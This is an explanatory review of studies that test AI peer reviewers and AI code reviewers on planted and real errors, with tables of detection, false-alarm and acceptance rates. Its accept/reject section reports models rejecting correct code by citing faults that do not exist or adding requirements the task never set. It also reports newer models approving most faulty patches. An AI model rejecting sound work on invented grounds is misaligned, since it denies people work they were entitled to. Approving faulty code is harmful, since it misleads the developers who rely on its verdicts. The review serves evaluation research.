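In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve reviewing systems. Each altered copy had four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one more general error, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. The table shows the share of the astrophysics errors that three models found when given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions.

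| Model | One-sentence prompt | 978-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

With a one-line prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini, so two people who give the same paper to different chatbots this way may get very different reviews. Detailed instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. For most systems, the false alarm rate on the unaltered copies was below 10%, so GPT-5.5's result can't be explained by indiscriminate criticism.

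AI reviewers miss some errors for reasons that have little to do with leniency. In astrophysics, most systems found at most 27% of the planted citation errors, such as a reversed account of a cited paper's conclusion. Skepthical, the team's own system, which is required to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, several systems without that requirement found nearly 60%.

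Two small open models built for reviewing papers found at most 2.8% of the errors in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews. Their size may be part of the reason, but if most human reviews don't report such errors, a model that imitates those reviews has little chance of learning to report them.

### What isn't on the page

Deleted text is harder to notice than altered text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing a passage and some by removing one. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the disclosures about preregistration and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reader should then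 ask whether the researchers left out any measures, but no system did.

Omissions matter for leniency because a reviewer who doesn't ask for missing information in effect gives the paper the benefit of the doubt. The models did catch some of the deletions. Litvak did not test human reviewers, who may be no better at catching them.

Detection rates have risen quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested automated error-checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. These systems only had to look for errors, whereas a reviewer must also decide which errors matter and say so.

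### Real mistakes

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one, because the altered sentence may clash with the text around it. People who checked 50 of the contradictions in *Beyond Imitation* judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

The same team therefore tested its system on papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, and compared its criticisms with the authors' explanations of what was wrong. The system raised a similar problem for 26% of the papers and exactly matched the explanation for 16%. The best older system scored 18% and 9%. These figures are far below the 70% for planted contradictions in main claims.

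The difference between real and planted errors probably does not explain the whole drop. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted contradictions were in AI papers. Some authors also gave vague explanations. One wrote only that a particular lemma had a flaw, and a review that called the lemma's proof unconvincing got no credit under the strict grading. Newer models would surely do better. Still, a system that detects 70% of planted errors may not find 70% of the mistakes in a real submission.

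Published papers are rarely free of real mistakes, which also makes false alarms harder to count. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker to count mistakes in published AI papers. According to the peer-review newsletter Scalene, it found 60% of the errors that the team had injected, and 83% of the mistakes it reported were real. A complaint about a supposedly clean paper may therefore be correct, so it needs checking before it is counted as a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues did this with LLM judges and computer checks.

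### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest test outside the laboratory took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, which reviewed papers between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. The system wrote all of them in under a day for less than a dollar per paper, using computing credits that OpenAI donated.

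The system first converted each PDF into text, keeping the original for figures and layout. It then reviewed the paper in five stages: story (the paper's problem and argument), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had its own instructions and access to the earlier results. The model could run Python code to check mathematics and algorithms in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web for related work in the significance stage. The system then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as revealing the authors' identities, and a person inspected the results.

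Senior committee members and area chairs could read the AI reviews when deciding which papers to advance to the second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could respond to both the AI and human reviews.

To test the system, the team had an LLM plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The team compared the full system with a single prompt and with the stage designed for each kind of error.

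| Kind of planted error | Number | Found by a single prompt | Found by the matching stage | Reported in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found 50% more errors than the single prompt. It was best at correctness and worst at significance, where it missed more than half of the errors. The dedicated stage for significance found 82 of the 154 errors, but the final reviews reported only 69, because the system dropped some errors while condensing its notes or revising the draft. A detection rate usually hides this loss, and an area chair can't tell from the review whether an error was dropped or never found.

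### What the AAAI committee and authors thought

The organisers also surveyed authors and committee members and received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, from -2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria.

AI reviews had their biggest advantage in identifying technical errors, where they scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews. They also scored higher for raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61) and for thoroughness (by 0.48). But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

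These averages call for some caution because the survey was voluntary, and authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, pooling the two groups makes the human reviews look worse than they were. Authors also had less reason to resent the AI review, because it never recommended rejecting their paper.

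Committee members gave more mixed answers, with 46.6% agreeing that the AI review had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching and 21.3% disagreeing. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Just 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

In the written comments, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other common complaints were nitpicking and excessive length. *Beyond Imitation* sorted the criticisms in reviews by subject and found a similar difference in emphasis. Human reviewers concentrated on novelty and clarity, while the team's system focused more on whether the work was valid. An AI reviewer of this kind is likely to be strict about errors, such as a faulty table, but lenient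 about sound experiments of little value.

The pilot had no comparison group, but the small share of people who changed their minds suggests that any effect on decisions was modest.

### Reviews judged side by side

Another way to assess reviews is to show people or models two reviews of the same paper and ask which is better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to give the human side every advantage by using 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

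Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with its human counterpart. To prevent GPT-5.5 from favouring whichever review came first, the team ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times. The AI reviews won by wide margins overall and in each of the seven areas GPT-5.5 considered, including the manuscript's weaknesses.

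GPT-5.5 based its overall ranking on the reviews alone. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which the model also had the manuscript. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and never preferred the human review in both presentation orders. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors, unaware that an AI had written one review in each pair, judged ten pairs each and preferred the AI's review 26 times out of 30. Incorrect claims were about three times as common in the human reviews as in the AI ones.

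This is strong evidence that a recent model can write better feedback than a well-paid expert, but much weaker evidence about leniency. RapidPeer tells reviewers to help the author revise and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. Neither the experts nor Claude had to decide whether the work should be published, and a reviewer can give excellent advice on a paper and still be too willing to accept it. Turner makes the same distinction and would leave publication decisions to an accountable editor.

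Other comparisons have produced different results. King and Worthington cite a study by Rajakumar and colleagues of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study by Zancanaro and colleagues of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know which reviews came from an AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the AI tools differed and the studies measured different things. A review with fewer points can still be the better one.

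Lemberger and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who had compared AI and human reviews of their own papers. According to Heng Li's summary, they rated the human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. Most wanted to use AI to check manuscripts before submission, not to replace human reviewers.

### Heng Li's objections

Li doubts that studies like King and Worthington's show AI reviews to be better, partly because these studies use an AI to judge AI reviews, and Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers make similar judgments. King and Worthington had anticipated this objection. They used a judge from a different company than their reviewer, and the AI reviews were still rated better when the team rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style. These precautions address bias toward a model family or a writing style, but they can't rule out that LLMs from different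 companies have similar standards for good criticism.

Using former editors as judges answers that objection, but Li argues that they could not properly assess a review's scientific depth because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or dedicated reviewer would. King and Worthington's best reply is the check in which the judge had the full manuscript. That judge was an AI, GPT-5.5, so neither test answers both objections. A test with editors who had to read each manuscript before choosing would answer both, and ten papers would be enough for a start.

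Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the clinical trial experiment has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. That is a fair point about reviewing as a whole, but it is less persuasive as a defence of human reviewers, since finding a broken randomisation procedure is surely part of their job.

The last objection concerns the people who receive the reviews. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. AAAI did not require authors to answer its AI reviews point by point, which may be one reason authors liked those reviews. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally say they prefer human reviews. That is hard to reconcile with the AAAI survey, in which authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Li also concedes that authors may simply favour the review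 that gives them less work.

### Tone, hedging and severity

Few studies have measured tone directly. The closest evidence is Lemberger and colleagues' politeness ratings, which suggest that AI reviews are more polite than human ones. But a polite review can still state plainly that the main result is wrong, so the ratings don't show that AI reviewers soften the wording of their criticism.

In Guo's experiment with two versions of Claude Opus, swapping one version's critiques for the other's had about a third less effect when another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language. The original wording may account for that third, unless the rewriting also removed some of the substance. The readers were LLMs, and an area chair might be harder or easier to sway.

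The evidence is better on whether AI reviewers judge the severity of faults correctly, and most of it suggests that they exaggerate. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, 45 scientists judged the correctness, significance and evidence of individual comments on papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some comments came from three AI reviewers and others from the journals' own reviewers. Scalene lists faults that are typical of the AI reviewers and rare in people, including an overly critical stance that inflates minor issues. The AAAI respondents made the same complaint.

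Inflating small faults can have the same effect as leniency. Suppose researchers describe their trial as randomised, but according to their methods section, doctors chose who got the drug. One reviewer lists 30 concerns, the seventeenth of which is a request to clarify how patients were allocated. Another writes three sentences, starting with the point that the trial was not randomised and its main result can't be trusted. A judge counting planted errors might well credit both reviewers with finding this one. But an area chair who reads the first review learns that the paper has many things to fix, which is true of almost every paper, and may accept it on condition that the authors tidy it up.

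In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught the most planted errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. At most about one comment in seven could have matched a planted error. The rest may have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but someone would have to read all 51 comments on a paper to find the few that matter.

Scores can hide a fatal flaw in a similar way. If a reviewer gives a paper 8 out of 10 for originality, presentation and experiments, but 2 for the proof on which everything rests, the average is 6.5, which looks like a modest acceptance. A sensible reviewer would base the decision on the lowest mark, because one false step in the proof leaves the theorem unproved. Nobody has shown that LLMs average in this way. If they do, it would help explain why GPT-5 scored papers so generously in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, despite listing many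 concerns.

Benchmarks could test this with small changes. Those by Zubeldia and colleagues, Litvak, the Sakana team and the AAAI team all give credit when a review identifies the planted error, regardless of how much weight the review gives it. A researcher could plant one fatal error and several trivial ones in a paper, then record which error the reviewer lists first, whether it calls the fatal one fatal, and how far its score falls below its score for the clean copy. If the reviewer reports the fatal error but doesn't lower its score, it is being lenient, since it detected the error.

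## How many known defects AI code reviewers find

Researchers can test code reviewers on real bugs that developers have already found and fixed, so they rarely need to plant errors. A researcher can go back to the pull request that introduced a bug, have an AI review it as though it were new, and check whether the review mentions the bug. Several benchmarks (standard tests) work this way, but they don't measure whether the reviewer would approve the change.

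### How a code review benchmark works

The researchers collect real pull requests and list the known defects in them. An AI reviews the pull requests without seeing the list. A judge, usually another LLM, then decides which of the AI's comments describe a defect on the list.

Some lists of known defects come from later bug fixes. To trace a bug to its origin, researchers run git blame on the lines that the fix changed. This command shows which earlier change last touched each line, but it can point to the wrong pull request, such as one that only moved the line. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had an LLM check 1,168 such matches and kept only 736. Other lists come from the comments that human reviewers made at the time.

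Recall is the share of known defects that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that are right. Suppose ten pull requests contain ten known defects in total, and an AI writes 20 comments, four of which each describe a different known defect. Then

recall = 4/10 = 40%

precision = 4/20 = 20%

This precision calculation counts every comment that doesn't match the list as wrong. If 11 of the unmatched comments point out real but unlisted problems, 15 of the 20 comments are right and precision rises to 75%, while recall stays at 40%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they counted correct comments about unlisted problems.

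### CR-Bench-v2 and the third of defects found

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 bug reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the code that fixed the bug. An LLM removed the bugs it classified as not preventable by a more careful review. The team then traced the remaining bugs with git blame and kept only those that led back to a single pull request. This left 584 bugs, including 174 from a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked by hand. The published results cover only these 174.

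The team tested nine systems, made up of four models in two versions each and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google. The "single-shot" version of each model read the change once and wrote its comments. The "Reflexion" version also reread its own review and looked for bugs it had missed.

Each pull request has one known defect. The known-defect detection rate is the share of pull requests for which at least one comment identifies that defect, so it is a form of recall. The usefulness rate is a generous form of precision:

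usefulness = (comments on the known defect + other valid suggestions) / all comments

Three LLMs judged every comment separately. The table gives the average of their results.

| System | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single-shot | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, single-shot | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 33.7% | 72.6% |
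| Gemma 4 31B, single-shot | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Reflexion | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single-shot | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Reflexion | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The best systems found about a third of the known defects. They did better on high-severity defects, and after rereading their reviews, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 46% and 49% of these.

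Gemini Code Assist found about 14 of the 174 defects, although the judges considered more than three quarters of its comments useful. The usefulness rate doesn't account for defects that a review misses. A reviewer whose only comment on each pull request correctly pointed out a misleading variable name would score 100% for usefulness without finding any of the known defects. Developers see an AI reviewer's comments but not the defects it missed, so asking them whether it is helpful tells a team little about how carefully it checks the code.

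GPT-5.2, the strongest model, shows the same pattern. Its Reflexion version wrote about 1,600 comments, and the judges called nearly 90% of them useful. It found only about 57 of the known defects, so most of the useful comments must have been about something else.

The usefulness figures are also much less reliable than the detection figures. The AI judges may have been lenient, because under their instructions they were to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. For Gemini Code Assist, the three judges' usefulness rates ranged from 58% to 98%, while their detection rates ranged only from 7.5% to 8.6%. When the team reworded the judges' instructions for GPT-5.2's Reflexion comments, usefulness varied from 44% to 99% and detection from 29% to 35%.

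Google's tool probably made fewer comments than most of the other systems, judging by the wide margin of error on its usefulness rate. Vendors have a reason to limit the number of comments, because engineers complain about noisy ones. When a tool makes few comments, it may miss a defect because the model didn't detect it or because the product filtered out the comment.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, suggested a trade-off, because reviewers told to find every problem also produced many spurious comments. In the newer results, a second look raised both detection and usefulness for all four models. GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose by 10 percentage points just from rereading its review, so it could recognise some of the defects it had first missed.

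Several features of the test may have lowered the scores. The eight systems the team built could not run code or open other files in the project. Some of the pull requests may not contain the listed defect, because the published procedure has no step like the one that led Yang and colleagues to discard over a third of their matches. Other factors may have raised the scores, since SWE-bench is public and models may have seen some of the fixes in training. More than a third of the 174 pull requests come from one project, the web framework Django.

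### Benchmarks based on human comments

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) takes its list of known defects from human reviewers' comments. The benchmark has 350 merged pull requests, mostly in Python, and Kumar scored eight models on a sample of 100. Given only the code change and a short summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. DeepSeek V3 found the most, 31.2%, closely followed by Claude Haiku 4.5.

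Kumar then gave the models more context, such as related functions and outlines of the tests. The overall score, which combines recall, precision and several penalties, fell for all eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.190 to 0.135 with the first addition and to 0.122 with the second. Kumar attributes the decline to diluted attention, where models lose track of the changed lines when other code surrounds them.

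That finding may not apply to current tools. Even the largest version gave the model only about 2,500 preselected tokens (word fragments), while many AI reviewers now search the project themselves and read far more. The prompt also asked for four to six issues per pull request, which limits recall on pull requests where human reviewers had raised more.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested AI reviewers on code reviews with several rounds, in which the author revises the code and the reviewer checks it again. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 tasks in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds each. For every round, the answer key lists the defects that human reviewers raised and whether each is new, still open, resolved or has reappeared. The AI sees the current code and the discussion so far.

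Zheng and colleagues prompted seven models directly, and these found between 34% (Qwen3 Max) and 63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the known defects. GPT-5.2 found 56%. Two existing review tools, running on six of the same models, did worse, finding between 13% and 44%. All these figures are inflated because the discussion the models could read sometimes already described the defect.

The word "defect" is broad here. Nearly two thirds of the defects concern documentation, layout, code structure or missing tests rather than the program's behaviour. Almost half are trivial or minor, a category that includes spelling mistakes. Recall counts all defects equally, so missing a misspelt comment lowers it as much as missing a crash. On average, the models found 52% of major and critical defects and 40% of trivial and minor ones.

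The models' errors in tracking defects don't suggest general leniency. When a model found a defect but gave it the wrong status, it treated a resolved defect as new or still open in 56% of cases and an open defect as resolved in only 16%. These shares depend partly on how many defects of each kind the benchmark contains, but they show that AI reviewers often keep objecting to defects the author has already fixed.

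### GitHub Copilot and known vulnerabilities

The worst published result comes from an early test of GitHub Copilot's code review. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested the February 2025 public preview on seven sets of code with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities between them. The sets included mobile apps, web services and small artificial examples. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling or minor style points.

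On WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program for teaching web security, Copilot reported reviewing 1,011 of 1,019 files and made one comment, about a typo. On a version of the network tool Wireshark with known memory bugs, it covered 878 files and made no comments. A developer could easily take these results to mean that the code has no security flaws.

Part of the test was unlike ordinary reviewing, because Amro and Alalfi submitted whole programs as single pull requests. Few human reviewers would find much in a change of a thousand files. But size can't explain all the missed defects. One example had only nine files and was built to show SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. Copilot reviewed four of the files and commented only on spelling.

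Copilot's reviews were also inconsistent. It made no comments on one JavaScript program at first, but made seven when asked to review it again, including some about password fields and unsafe input.

Copilot has changed a lot since then. By November 2026 it offered several levels of effort, and it can now approve pull requests where administrators allow it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave Copilot's comments to two Claude models that were repairing code. The newer Copilot commented too much on five pull requests that had no defects, and each model edited the code in response to its comments in 12 of 15 runs on those pull requests.

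This doesn't show that Copilot now catches the vulnerabilities it missed in 2025. Rerunning the original test with the programs split into normal-sized pull requests would take little effort and help show whether it does. The 2025 result is good evidence about the preview product, but until someone reruns the test, we can't infer much from it about the product's successor.

### What newer models find

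Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on more recent models. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and developers discovered the other half afterwards. The AI could explore the whole project and run code, but was not told that each change contained a bug. A bug counted as found only if it appeared among the AI's top five comments.

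| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Averaged over both halves, detection rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which came out about five months later. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

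GPT-5-mini was also tested in CR-Bench-v2, where the bugs also came to light after merging. It found 33.4% of such bugs here and 33.7% there. The two tests differ in many ways, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the low scores in CR-Bench-v2 are due in large part to the age and size of the models. The claim that AI reviewers miss two thirds of known defects is out of date for open-source code.

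AI reviewers may find a smaller share of bugs in private code. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two large projects inside one company, and detection rates were up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source tasks. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap. Familiarity with the open-source code may explain some of the rest, since the private code can't have been in the models' training data.

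The ten models did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or any GPT-6 model. The latest evidence on the Claude 5.5 family concerns verdicts instead of comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that every model and setting tested accepted at least 45% of faulty patches.

### Whether a missed defect means a lenient review

A reviewer who misses a bug lets it through, whatever the reason. But these benchmarks don't measure how many of the same bugs people miss, so they don't show whether AI reviewers are more lenient than people.

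Every properly traced bug in CR-Bench-v2 got past the original reviewers, so human recall on that list is zero, even though the pull requests for the 174 scored bugs had an average of 36 comments. If a list is instead made from human comments, the reviewers together score 100%. CRBugBench draws equally on bugs caught before and after merging, so people score 50%. These three figures result from how the researchers built their lists and don't measure human skill.

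Yang and colleagues also report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is the average of 100% for the half that people had already caught and 64.2% for the half they had missed. Since Opus 5 finds many bugs that human reviewers miss, it is hard to argue that it is the more careless reviewer.

Kumar concludes that AI review is far below human expert performance, but had no people review the sample. Kumar estimates a gap of 20 to 40 percentage points by assuming that a second human reviewer would find 50 to 70% of the first one's issues, a range taken from a 2013 paper. The clinical trial experiment described earlier tested people and LLMs on the same errors, and the people did much worse. Nobody has shown that the same is true of code, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people would score high.

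Human comments are also a poor standard for measuring how many defects AI reviewers find. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned such comments into automatic tests in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. A coding program revised each pull request according to the AI's review, and the review passed if the revised code passed the test. Four review tools together solved only about 40% of the tasks. In one case, a human reviewer had objected that a 200-character limit on a database field was too short and asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a weaker remedy, either a higher limit or a note explaining the existing one. Because the test required the human reviewer's solution, Claude Code's review failed, just as it would have if it had missed the defect.

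Even a careful list leaves out real defects. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 136 defects in 50 pull requests. Each time experts reviewed the same pull requests again, they found real problems that the previous pass had missed. At least three AI tools agreed on 41 concerns that were not on the list. The team, which includes employees of companies that sell AI reviewers, also notes that every vendor that publishes a benchmark comes first on it.

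*CodeReviewBench* offers another standard, which counts a comment as correct if the developer then acts on it. Recall is then the share of developer-fixed issues that the tool had raised. Across 11 tools, precision rankings under this standard agreed fairly well with those under the expert list (a correlation of 0.69), but recall rankings did not reliably agree. A tool's recall therefore depends heavily on whether experts' lists or developers' fixes define what it should have found.

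The LLM judges also introduce some error. Three developers labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments for Pereira and colleagues, and pairs of them agreed 48% to 75% of the time. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the developers' majority label 72% of the time. Its most common mistake was labelling a comment as only a valid suggestion when it had identified the known defect, so the true detection rates may be slightly higher than those published.

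### Why AI reviewers miss defects

The causes of the misses are better evidence about leniency than the number of misses. Zheng and colleagues had four programmers sort the models' errors by apparent cause. In 15.2% of the missed defects, the model had treated a partial fix as complete, and in 6.5% it had accepted the author's assurances without checking the code. These two causes, which account for about a fifth of the misses, look like leniency. The more common causes were losing track of a defect from an earlier round (25.1%), missing effects on other files (23.4%) and failing to understand what the code was supposed to do (22.3%). The programmers had to infer these causes from the models' output, so the percentages are rough.

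Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The AI opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but it correctly described the bug in only 56.2%, so most failures came after it had opened the right file. It ran code in only about 8% of its steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

Some of these failures involved too much trust in the author. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the code didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it was meant to do, yet every model endorsed it. In another case, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it. A person who took the author's word like this would seem lenient, but the remedy is to test the author's claims rather than to use a harsher tone.

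A high threshold for commenting explains some of the other misses. The standard instructions in Yang and colleagues' tests encouraged the models to report only important findings. When the team asked for more comprehensive reviews, the share of bugs Opus 4.8 found rose by about 6 percentage points, and the cost rose by roughly 10%. Opus 5, which already made twice as many comments, gained almost nothing. The new instructions may also have made Opus 4.8 search harder, so the gain doesn't show how many bugs it had previously noticed but not reported.

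Every change in CR-Bench-v2 and CRBugBench is supposed to contain a known bug, so neither benchmark has bug-free changes for counting false alarms, as studies of planted errors do with unaltered papers. A better test would include changes that have run for years without trouble, to show how often each reviewer raises a false alarm. It would also give the same set to developers who haven't seen the code before, to provide the missing human baseline, and record both comments and verdicts.

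## When AI code reviewers accept or reject a change

Some studies include correct code and record whether the reviewer accepts or rejects each change, so they show whether a reviewer is too strict or too lenient. In these studies, some models reject most of the correct code, and others approve most of the faulty code.

### Correct code that models reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. They took over 700 tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and used a correct and a faulty version of each function. The models could not run the code.

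Each model answered three prompts. The "direct" prompt asked only for a yes or no. The "explain" prompt asked for a reason after the yes or no, and the "full" prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected function if the answer was no. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of faulty functions accepted, then the percentage of correct functions rejected.

| Model | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
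|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 2 / 26 | 4 / 36 | 11 / 35 |
| | Explain | 0 / 59 | 0 / 74 | 5 / 45 |
| | Full | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 | 5 / 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct | 9 / 26 | 10 / 35 | 23 / 25 |
| | Explain | 7 / 23 | 11 / 35 | 23 / 23 |
| | Full | 5 / 34 | 8 / 40 | 18 / 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 2 / 26 | 7 / 59 | 5 / 40 |
| | Explain | 1 / 34 | 7 / 56 | 3 / 40 |
| | Full | 1 / 36 | 5 / 62 | 3 / 50 |
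| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 17 / 57 | 4 / 75 | 28 / 53 |
| | Explain | 7 / 87 | 0 / 92 | 5 / 88 |
| | Full | 6 / 84 | 2 / 88 | 30 / 78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Direct | 7 / 36 | 5 / 61 | 40 / 40 |
| | Explain | 15 / 31 | 7 / 48 | 40 / 33 |
| | Full | 5 / 49 | 4 / 74 | 28 / 63 |

(GPT-4o's "full" figures come from a second run, whose false rejection rates were within three points of the first.)

On HumanEval and MBPP, every model made more false rejections than false acceptances with every prompt. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because a short requirement can have more than one sensible reading and the benchmark counts only one as correct. But this ambiguity can't explain why a model rejects far more of the same functions with some prompts than with others.

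The full prompt produced more false rejections than the direct prompt for all five models on all three benchmarks. It also reduced false acceptances in all but one case. For GPT-4o on HumanEval and MBPP, it prevented at most 23 false acceptances and added 344 false rejections.

In signal detection terms, switching from the direct to the full prompt mostly changes the models' thresholds. On MBPP, Claude's discrimination (d') stays at about 1.3 while its threshold (c) rises from 0.86 to 0.96. On HumanEval, Gemini's discrimination stays at 2.0 while its threshold rises from 0.36 to 0.59.

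### Why asking for a fix makes models stricter

Asking for only an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but made Mistral more lenient. Only the request for a fix made all five models reject more correct code.

Jin and Chen think the longer prompts push models towards finding fault. Both longer prompts asked for the yes or no before the explanation, so if a model followed the instructions, writing the explanation can't have caused it to reject the code. The request itself probably made "no" more likely, since an instruction to say what is wrong and repair it implies that something is wrong.

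GPT-4o's contradictions fit this account. In 93% of the 61 cases where its explanation contradicted its verdict, it had rejected the code and then argued that the code was fine. When Gemini contradicted itself, it tended to accept the code and then describe a defect in it.

When models rejected correct code, they usually cited faults that did not exist. In 4,190 explanations for these rejections, the models claimed a logic error 48% of the time, often without giving an input that would show it, and added a requirement that was not in the task 14% of the time. They rarely objected to style or speed.

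Jin and Chen also used the model's proposed fixes to check its rejections. Their filter ran the original function and the "corrected" one on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse. Average false rejections fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, with only small increases in false acceptances. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct functions pass, and reviewers seldom have that advantage.

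### From short functions to real patches

Unlike in this task, the requirement for a pull request is often incomplete, the code depends on other files, and the reviewer may be able to run it. Most of the models Jin and Chen tested are also old. Shen and colleagues tested newer models on a task much closer to real work and found the opposite error.

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 patches that AI coding agents had written for Django, the web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but after stricter tests and a check of every label, 55 were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort levels and could read the whole project and run its own tests.

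Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Their d' was about 1.2, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.3 on MBPP, but their c was about -0.8, compared with 0.9 for Sonnet. By these measures, they were about as good as Sonnet at telling correct code from faulty code, but they were lenient while Sonnet was strict.

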